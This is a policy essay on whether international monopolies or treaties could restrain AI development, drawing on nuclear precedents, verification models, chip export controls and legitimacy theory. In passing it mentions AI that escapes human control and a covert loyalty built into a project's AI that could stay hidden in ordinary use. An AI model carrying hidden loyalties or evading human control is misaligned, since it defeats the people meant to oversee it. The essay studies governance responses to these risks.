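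Human inspectors could do some of the verification until the equipment is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors with broad access to AI laboratories could verify a slowdown immediately. This is probably the quickest method, but it worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector who understands an experiment well enough to judge whether it is forbidden may also learn how to repeat it. Plan A avoids part of this problem by making the research public, so there would be fewer secrets to steal. The location and protection of a data centre would still be sensitive.

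Military uses are the hardest to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable approaches for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that members might see this difference in treatment as unfair. A government would also have good reason to suspect a rival's military data centres more than the rival's commercial ones.

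Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to find what inspectors miss. The MIRI draft would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. It would also have officials interview AI researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A large secret project would probably need some of these people, so their sudden absence from public work could be a warning. A few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to notice. Even a large project could stay secret for years, as the Soviet smallpox programme did until defectors exposed it.

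### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The MIRI draft's limits would have to fall over time, as MAGIC's would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years the treaty would have to ban training at the level where monitoring now begins.

The same arithmetic applies to the clusters that may remain unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days, and after four years in about nine days. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

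Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Steady improvement would give governments time to lower the limit, but another invention like the transformer might make the limit obsolete before they knew anything had changed.

The MIRI draft would ban most of the research that leads to such improvements. Plan A would restrict the use of dangerous algorithms but let companies discover and publish them. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments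 were willing to adopt them. Another reader argued that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute, which would make a sudden breakthrough on small machines less likely. But a single breakthrough of this kind could still defeat the agreement.

Automated AI research would weaken the MIRI draft's limits on training, as it would MAGIC's. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think running existing models would obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. They warned that monitoring would become harder as models grew more capable. Companies already monitor some users for dangerous requests, but Scher and colleagues did not know how complete that monitoring was.

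### How far governments have gone

The MIRI draft includes a possible path to the treaty in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare common principles, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about major AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
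3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the delay to work on safety and the social effects of superintelligence.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

By December 2026 the two governments had carried out parts of the first two stages. They had agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither country a right to inspect the other's data centres.

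Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

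Neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted foreign inspection of its AI chips or a joint limit on AI training. No international body has the power to bar a country or company from developing AI. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One possible rule would require companies to devote 80 per cent of their computing budget to serving customers and 20 per cent to research and training. He guesses this might slow progress by a quarter to a half. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers copy many American ideas. The United States could adopt such a rule without a treaty or foreign inspectors, but it would have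 to give up part of its lead before learning whether China would follow.

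## When exclusion can be enforced against violators and outsiders

A ban on national plants or laboratories restrains a government only if other states can stop a violation before it succeeds or deter the government from attempting one. To stop a violation, they must detect it, decide what to do and respond in less time than breakout takes (the time test). To deter one, they must ensure that the loss a government expects if caught exceeds the gain it expects from cheating (the incentive test). States that never joined the ban raise a separate problem, because they may have broken no rule.

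### The time test

Suppose a government seizes one of the institution's enrichment plants and needs 12 months to make enough bombs to matter. (The figures in this example and the later ones are illustrative.) The plant's staff report the seizure the same day. Other states take two months to agree on a response and five more to destroy the plant, so they finish with five months to spare. If the government had already made the other parts of its bombs in secret and needed only four months, the same response would come three months too late.

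A violator building a secret plant makes progress before other states know about it. If the violator needs 36 months from the start of construction, and other states take 30 months to find the plant and seven to act, they are a month late even though they act as fast as before.

| Case | Time the violator needed | Time others took or expected to take |
|---|---|---|
| Converted airliners, 1930s | Hours or days | Hours with a League air force, far longer without one |
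| Seized atomic plant, 1946 plan | About a year, or much less after secret preparation | Less than a year, the consultants hoped |
| Soviet smallpox weapons | Unknown | Outsiders learned of the programme mainly from defectors |
| France's refusal of Euratom's supply rules | No new weapon at stake | Nearly seven years to a judgment |
| Iranian enrichment from 2002 | More than four years | More than four years to the first UN sanctions |
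| Iran under the 2015 limits | About a year | About a month to restore UN sanctions |

Detection was the main failure only in the Soviet case. France announced its position openly, and the world knew about the plant at Natanz from 2002, but years of argument followed in both cases. The 2015 agreement with Iran shows that governments can decide faster if they agree on the procedure in advance. But the test measures the time until the violator stops, and sanctions did not stop Iran in 2006 or 2025.

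It is much harder for other states to respond to the theft of model weights than to the seizure of a plant. A seized plant stays where it is, so other states know who has it and can cut off its electricity or bomb it. A thief who copies weights leaves the original working, so the owner may not notice. If the thief needs three days to move the files and start running the model, and the owner discovers the theft after 30 days, other states have failed the time test before they start discussing a response. They also cannot undo the theft, since the thief may have hidden more copies.

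A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. If a decisive advantage requires a large data centre working for several months, other states may have time to find and disable it. Otherwise the institution has to prevent the theft. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a capable state requires more. Companies may have improved since, but an institution staffed from rival countries would face a greater risk from insiders than they do.

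### The incentive test

Let *p* be the chance that other states catch a violator in time, *L* the violator's loss if they do, and *G* its gain if they don't. On average, a violator loses by cheating when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*.

Suppose a cheat gains 100 units if it goes undetected and loses 60 if it is caught and punished. If the chance of detection is 60 per cent and punishment is certain to follow, its expected gain is 40 and its expected loss is 36, so cheating is worthwhile. At 70 per cent, the expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 42, so it should stay honest. But if it thinks there is only an even chance that others will punish it after catching it, the expected loss falls to 21 and cheating is worthwhile again.

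The test is much stricter for a decisive technology. If the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 60, other states would have to catch more than 94 per cent of violations in time. They could threaten a heavier punishment instead, but that threat is hard to believe when a nuclear-armed government can threaten to retaliate. Baruch tried to remove the veto, which was a legal obstacle to punishment, but the threat of retaliation would have remained.

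The test explains why Euratom can discipline a fuel company, which gains little by breaking the rules and could lose its nuclear material. The only penalty the Court imposed on France, by contrast, was an order to pay costs. The test also explains why most governments gave up smallpox virus so readily, since they had little to gain by keeping it. It works less well when a government believes its rival is already cheating, because that government expects to lose by complying and the threat of sanctions may not outweigh the loss. Inspection therefore has to reassure honest members that others are complying, as well as catch violations.

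### Why inspection can make agreement impossible

The obvious way to pass both tests is to inspect more. Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain why states so often refuse. It has two rivals, one that might arm and one that wants to prevent it. In each round, the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to spend an amount *k* on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If it does arm, its rival detects the work with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. The state keeps the agreement if

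δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the state could get from a conflict once it has the new weapon, and *V* is what it would get if the agreement collapsed without one. The state gains the difference only if arming succeeds, but it spends *k* on arming either way. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, equal to what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The state loses this reward if its rival detects the work, or if arming succeeds and the weapon becomes known. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts gains and losses that come a round later.

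The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which rises if arming is quick or the weapon is decisive. There is also a maximum, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons learn other things that would help in an attack. If the inspected state opens itself too far, the rival would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so the state will refuse that much openness. Suppose the rival needs a 70 per cent chance of detection, but the inspected state becomes too vulnerable at anything above 50 per cent. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, and no agreement is possible.

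The model also implies that the time test would not matter if inspection revealed nothing of military use. The two states could then always agree, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, the slow state would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as fast as it could have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This assumes that the agreement does not affect its ability to respond. A state that closes its own enrichment plants or AI laboratories to join a monopoly may respond more slowly than before, so the time test matters more for a monopoly than for an ordinary arms limit. The 1946 plan tried to deal with this by putting plants in several countries.

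Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors could have established that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes only by searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning staff of the office that hid the weapons. The same office protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the searches, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

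Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to count them. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors in factories, because civil aircraft were easy to convert to military use. Britain resisted inspection. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. British ministers also feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The interwar aviation debate therefore involved both quarrels over the League's powers and an inspection problem that better drafting would not have solved.

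A narrower inspection can sometimes verify compliance without revealing more than a state will accept. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded access to any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms. The 1987 treaty stationed inspectors at a single production site on the Soviet side, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

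The historical evidence documents what officials feared better than it establishes how much the trade-off mattered overall. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem was therefore present in very large arms races, but this does not show that it caused them. Iraq is also an extreme case, since few inspected governments face an inspecting power that is organising a coup against them.

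### Does joint operation avoid the trade-off?

Joint operation reduces how much inspection states need, because inspectors only have to find forbidden sites, not judge how their owners use them. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made mechanised armies slower to build and violations easy to see. Such a ban would have been absurdly disruptive to civilian life, and their model leaves out bans of this kind. An international monopoly is meant to provide the same benefit with less disruption by having one institution supply the civilian goods that a ban would eliminate.

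Exclusion is easiest to enforce when the forbidden activity is large, slow and distinctive. Coe and Vaynman point out that making fissile material takes a few big plants, whereas a government can quickly turn that material into a weapon at a military base and disguise the work as conventional explosives testing. A monopoly on fissile material would therefore need fewer intrusive searches than a ban on assembling bombs. Training a very large AI model resembles making fissile material, while improving an algorithm is more like assembling a bomb.

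An international monopoly still requires searches for hidden plants, which a government may refuse for reasons unrelated to the ban. Inspections are usually assigned to an international staff to ease fears of spying, but UN status did not keep the CIA out of the inspection teams in Iraq. Scientists from rival states would also see the technology itself in a joint laboratory. They can learn how to build another plant, as Khan did at Almelo, whereas an inspector at a national plant might learn how to attack it.

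This exchange looks worthwhile for uranium, because a departing scientist still needs a large plant and years of work. It is more doubtful for AI, because the scientist could use much of what they know on any large cluster of chips.

### States that never consented

The tests above concern members that break a treaty, not countries that never joined it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. If 150 countries agreed that only a joint laboratory could train AI above some limit, a country that stayed out could lawfully exceed the limit.

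A treaty rule can still become binding on outsiders as customary law, if states generally follow it and do so because they regard it as law. This usually takes years. A state that persistently objects while the custom is forming is normally exempt, and the states that most need restraining are likely to object.

The UN Security Council offers a faster route. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions, so it can bind a state that never signed the relevant treaty. It has mostly given orders to particular countries, such as Iran, but in Resolution 1540 of April 2004, soon after the exposure of Khan's network, it made rules for all states. Every state must refuse to help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and control the relevant materials and exports. The vote was unanimous,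 although Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that fifteen governments should legislate for the rest.

The council could in principle use the same power to forbid all states to enrich uranium or train large AI models outside a joint institution. But governments accepted Resolution 1540 relatively easily because it restricted smugglers and terrorists, whom they wanted to stop anyway, while a monopoly would restrict the governments themselves. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, and the Charter does not require a member to abstain from a vote on enforcement against itself. The council could therefore impose an AI monopoly on Brazil or India without their agreement, but the United States or China could veto the monopoly or, having agreed to it, later veto any punishment for breaking it.

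### The dispute over seabed mining

A current dispute over metals on the ocean floor shows what happens when a great power stays outside a monopoly. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and puts all mining there under the International Seabed Authority. The Authority licenses states and companies to mine but doesn't mine itself, so it has a monopoly on permission rather than on mining. The United States never joined the convention, and since 1980 it has had its own law for licensing American companies to mine the same seabed.

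In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such licences. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon announced that it would seek permission to mine outside the Authority's system through an American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, with Nauru and Tonga as their state sponsors, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts.

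Detection was immediate because the president had published his order, but the response has been slow. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The two subsidiaries sued, complaining that they didn't know what they were accused of. On 18 July 2026, in *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the decision on extending the Nauru-sponsored contract. ICAS, a Washington think tank, reports that the Authority told the chamber it had not found either company in breach, and that the council extended the contract for five years two days after the order.

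The Authority gave up one of its few penalties when it extended the contract. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the subsidiary keeps exclusive exploration rights to its blocks of the Pacific seabed, after the council found that it had met all the criteria for renewal. The campaign group Greenpeace objects that the chamber had not ordered an extension. The council may have had little choice, though, if the inquiry had not yet established anything against the company. The inquiry continues, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*.

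Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that members reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate at the July 2026 session and discussed asking the tribunal for an opinion on activities outside the convention. They again failed to finish the rules for commercial mining, so companies still have no lawful way to start mining through the Authority. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) reports that 46 countries wanted a moratorium by the end of the Assembly that followed. A moratorium would bind the members but leave the United States free to continue.

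American regulators have certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such step under Trump, and conservation groups sued over it in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

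The United States has not joined the convention, but some international law still binds it. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, separates the convention's rules on who may mine from its rules on pollution. He argues that customary law obliges even a non-member to prevent harm, take due care and assess environmental effects beforehand, partly because clouds of sediment from mining drift beyond any licensed area. A similar argument might apply to a dangerous AI project, whose effects would also cross borders. Under that argument, an outsider would have to act carefully but would not have to stop.

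Members also have some power over the outsider's suppliers. Greenpeace reports that Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company, has agreed to provide the technology for the American venture. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada belong to the convention and could put pressure on companies within their reach. If they did, they would be using supply denial to protect the Authority's monopoly, which the treaty cannot impose on the United States.

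### Supply denial and the AI chip controls

Denying supplies to a state doesn't require its consent, and it can work before any violation by lengthening breakout time. AI chips look well suited to this approach. Belfield notes that many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the nuclear supply chain is easier to control, because controlling it disrupts less of the economy. Both points can be right, since a few governments can block the sale of AI chips but lose a great deal of trade by doing so.

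American policy in 2026 reflected both considerations. In January the Commerce Department relaxed its rules on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. It later tightened control over Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

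Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, going by their published speed. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its work among several sites. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because officials suspect that some advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand end up elsewhere, the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

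The same rule formally removed an export category for model weights, which the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. The controls therefore apply mainly to chips, and would do little to stop a Chinese company from running a copied model on chips it already has.

The November rule is a sign that earlier restrictions did not fully block access. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions.

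American export controls also do not stop China from using its own chips, and its chip industry is growing. The controls probably still delay China, but they push Chinese customers who might have preferred Nvidia towards domestic suppliers.

Belfield would use the supply of chips as a reward as well as a penalty. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. This would give outsiders a reason to join, which the present controls do not. The offer is most attractive to countries with no chip industry. China would value it less as its own chips improved, and might doubt that the offer would last, since the United States loosened its own rules in January and tightened them in November.

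## Who may exclude whom: consent, votes and the danger of the monopolist

An international monopoly bars states from an activity, including states that never agreed to the ban. Even if its members could enforce the ban, they would still have to explain what gave them the right to impose it.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. Officials of a legitimate institution may make rules and attach penalties to disobedience, and others have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. The paper is concerned with bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which, as a note points out, generally do not claim the right that states claim to exclude others from their field by force. An institution that could close a country's enrichment plants or AI laboratories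 would come much closer to claiming that right. It would probably have to meet the paper's standard for legitimacy and also justify the exclusion.

### Consent

If every affected state has agreed to a ban, few can fairly complain about it. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that violates its people's basic rights has no authority to consent on their behalf. They also reject requiring every state's agreement, because that would let any tyranny block a valuable institution.

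They give more weight to the consent of democracies and presume that an institution without it is illegitimate, but they do not think this consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. A weak democracy may have no realistic alternative to joining, and its voters have little influence over international officials. The institution's rules also affect people who live under dictatorships.

In the conference paper *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) defends a larger role for state consent. Requiring consent can protect small countries from great powers, and he doubts that the United Nations would exist without it. He asks why democratic consent should be necessary at all if it is as diluted and involuntary as Buchanan and Keohane believe. Their rule also leaves open whether India and Iceland should count equally, and what happens when democracies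 disagree.

Both worries about consent apply to a monopoly on AI. A country that joined to keep its access to advanced chips would have agreed under pressure. China's refusal would count for little under a test of democratic consent, but the monopoly could hardly work without China, just as the Baruch Plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

### Preventing harm to others

A town can stop a householder from storing explosives beside a school without the householder's consent. Buchanan and Keohane argue similarly that a democracy waging an unjust war could not discredit an institution for restraining such wars merely by opposing it. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* discusses a related argument that people should defer to an institution if it helps them act on reasons they already have. Governments already have reason to avoid a catastrophe, so if an international body can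 judge the danger better than governments that are racing one another, they should perhaps accept its judgment.

This is the strongest ground for excluding a country that has not consented, but it depends on the danger being real. Hatz lists disagreement about the risks as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Karlsson Schaffer's complaint that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreements as gaps in knowledge applies here too. Research might show how likely a new model is to escape human control, but it could not settle how much risk people should accept in return for better medicines.

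Preventing harm also justifies a ban more easily than a monopoly. If a plant is too dangerous for any country to run, the institution needs a further argument for running one itself, such as a need for reactor fuel that nobody else could safely supply. And if inspections could prevent the harm equally well, forbidding national plants would go too far. Buchanan and Keohane doubt an institution's legitimacy when a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits without excessive transition costs. The right to exclude therefore depends partly on how well inspections would work.

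### The charge of discrimination

Countries that propose to restrict a technology usually have it already, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later plans to limit uranium enrichment. The excluded countries see such rules as a way for the others to keep their advantage.

Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the technology's spread. This helps explain why the superpowers agreed, but it gives the countries they wanted to restrain no reason to think the rule fair.

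The usual reply is that wider possession endangers everyone, including the countries that want the technology. Suppose each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The yearly risk is about 2 per cent with two holders and almost 10 per cent with ten. This is a sound reason to limit the number of holders, but on the same figures, removing an existing holder would reduce the risk by about as much as keeping out a new one. The existing holders still have to explain why they should keep the technology while denying it to others.

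States that exclude others can answer part of the charge against them by accepting limits of their own. Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but this helps only as far as the nuclear powers keep the promise. They can also make exclusion depend on a country's conduct, as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. A country excluded under that agreement could improve its regulation of AI, whereas no country can now become a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty requires it to have exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The chip-making countries would still have the most influence over the standard that AI regulation had to meet.

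### When sharing benefits is an answer

For many poorer countries the immediate problem is having too little of the technology. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that many people there worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses". According to a UN report he cites, seven rich countries were in all of the prominent international AI initiatives examined, and more than a hundred countries were in none.

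Benefit sharing answers the charge of discrimination if the excluded countries get what they legitimately wanted the technology for, can rely on receiving it, and have a say in the terms. WHO's diagnostic service came fairly close to meeting these conditions for laboratories that gave up smallpox virus. Iran could not rely on Eurodif. Outsiders might not be able to rely on MacAskill's AGI project either, since its members could vote to end a country's good standing.

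If these conditions are missing, governments may still comply in return for the benefits. A government may accept them because refusing would leave it worse off, while still thinking the rule unjust. This can keep a ban working for years, but the government has reason to leave once it can gain more by developing the technology. Buchanan and Keohane expect support based on moral reasons to be more stable, since interests change and threats lose credibility.

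Karlsson Schaffer would also ask who benefits within each country. His example is an agreement to prevent irregular migration, which might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries at the expense of the migrants. Similarly, a government could accept a share of AI profits that never reaches its citizens.

### Accountability and secrecy

Buchanan and Keohane's full standard of legitimacy requires more than democratic consent. An institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and must broadly live up to its own goals and procedures. Because outsiders can rarely check all this directly, the institution should publish information, justify its main decisions, and let outsiders challenge its goals and even the choice of whom it answers to. The World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors, but being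 accountable to somebody is not enough to make an institution legitimate.

They argue that if an institution refuses to provide the information, outsiders should react as they would to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. An international monopoly would sometimes have to refuse, because it could not publish bomb designs or the weights of a dangerous model. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended keeping all nations "thoroughly informed at all times" about the Authority's operations, but also put the Authority in charge of research on atomic explosives.

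A monopoly could publish its votes, budgets, safety rules and accidents, and show the rest to inspectors from several countries, whom outsiders would have to trust. WHO similarly publishes inspection reports on the smallpox laboratories with sensitive details removed. Secrecy may also protect less than its defenders expect. Hatz summarises an argument by Toby Ord that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas from an AI project would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

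Openness would help most with disputes about facts, but it would not satisfy a country that believed it had too few votes.

### How the monopolist could become the danger

One member or a small group could capture the institution without formally controlling it. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) enforced its lending rules less strictly when a borrower had rich and powerful patrons. A monopoly's inspectors could come under similar pressure to overlook violations by an ally of the largest member.

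A monopoly's staff and leaders could also abuse their positions. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the United Nations let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and at least one senior UN official profited. Neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the secretary-general's office had followed the prescribed procedures. Similar corruption in a nuclear or AI monopoly could be much more dangerous, because an official could sell the technology itself.

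The leaders of an AI monopoly might need very few people to abuse it, because AI systems could do work that would otherwise require human accomplices. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would forbid the project from making its AI loyal to any single person or country. Members would need some way to verify compliance, since a hidden loyalty might not show in ordinary use.

Mistakes are harder to find when nobody else does the same work. Scientists quickly corrected the 1946 claims about denatured fuel because the State Department had published them, whereas secrecy protected General Groves's forecast of a long American lead from correction. Two cases prove little, but a monopoly would protect more mistakes in this way unless it deliberately gave outsiders access.

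The monopoly could also become permanent. Intelsat lost its position when rivals launched cheaper satellites, but a monopoly on a dangerous technology would ban such rivals. Forethought adds that an AGI project that had in effect become a world government could return power to others, for example by releasing its models, but only if it chose to.

The realistic alternative to an international monopoly may also be concentrated control. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that a few companies control the computing power, cloud services and models behind frontier AI. An international body with votes and inspectors might be more accountable than the companies' chief executives. But the companies have competitors and must obey national courts, whereas a successful monopoly would have no competitors and might not have to obey any court.

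### What the safeguards cost

Designers have proposed several safeguards, most of which make the institution slower or harder to secure.

| Safeguard | Main danger it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajorities | One member controls decisions | Slower decisions, and a minority can demand concessions |
| Divided custody | A thief or member takes the material or weights | Work stops if enough holders withhold their parts |
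| Several sites | A host country seizes everything | More places to guard |
| Outside research | Errors go unnoticed | Useful methods may reach violators |
| Sunset clauses | The monopoly becomes permanent | Members may prepare to race before the end date |
| National power to shut down | Leaders ignore the rules | False alarms and blackmail |

The effect of a supermajority depends on what happens when a vote fails. If two-thirds of the votes are needed to stop a dangerous training run, a little over a third can keep it going. Requiring two-thirds to continue lets the same minority stop the run, which is safer inside the institution but gives a secret programme outside it more chance to catch up.

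Divided custody involves a similar choice. If nine countries each held one part of an encrypted model and any six parts could unlock it, a thief would need six parts, and any four countries could block its use. Requiring eight parts would make theft harder, but any two countries could lock out the other seven.

A shutdown switch is most useful if one country can use it alone, but this also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose each of nine countries has a 2 per cent chance of using its switch wrongly in a given year. If these chances are independent, the yearly risk of a needless shutdown is about 17 per cent. If any two countries had to act together, the risk would fall to just over 1 per cent, but a single country that correctly saw a danger could no longer stop the work.

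Outside researchers could look for errors without having the dangerous technology themselves. Plan A goes furthest in allowing this, because it would make the research public and, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, let anyone run the same experiments. A monopoly could not do the same without giving up much of its exclusivity. It could perhaps let approved outsiders test its models on its own computers, but it would then be choosing who checks its work.

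A sunset clause has force only if the monopoly ends unless members renew it. The smallpox stocks survived every deadline because destroying them required WHO's members to agree. An automatic end would give members more power to demand changes, but it would also make the dangerous activity lawful on a date everyone could plan for.

### Whether to centralise AI governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether one international body should oversee AI or many bodies should share the work. Their question was mainly about who makes the rules. An argument for a single regulator does not by itself justify a single developer, because one regulator could supervise dozens of competing laboratories.

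They found that a central body can be powerful, save small countries the cost of attending many forums, and prevent contradictory policies. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, worked against climate policy by encouraging manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

But large institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months. The talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although a scattered system favours powerful countries that can send delegates everywhere. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, since strict rules keep some countries out.

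Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of the design mattered most and that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggested that a central body might cover a limited set of connected issues. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps.

AI governance has stayed fragmented, as they expected. Chesterman writes that governments at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 did not want an ambitious new institution and had no money for one. His essay reviews a 2025 book by Maas, one of the three authors, and objects that it often says what "we" should do. The states and companies with power over AI want different things, and the quality of a design does not by itself give them a reason to adopt it.

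China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, open to any state. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored it and 14 other AI initiatives by adding their emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting their emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel 0. The index treats safety and development as opposites, so an institution that emphasized both would score near zero. In June 2026 WAICO had a host city and a statement of purpose, but no published budget or voting rules. If it develops, countries that resent being excluded from a Western-led project will be able to join it instead.

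Other writers would improve the existing mixture of institutions. Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation to strengthen it because that is more realistic than creating a new central body. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and water supplies, which people managed through many overlapping groups. That is a good model where the arrangement can survive some cheating, as it often can in a fishery. It is less convincing for a technology that might give a single violator a decisive advantage.

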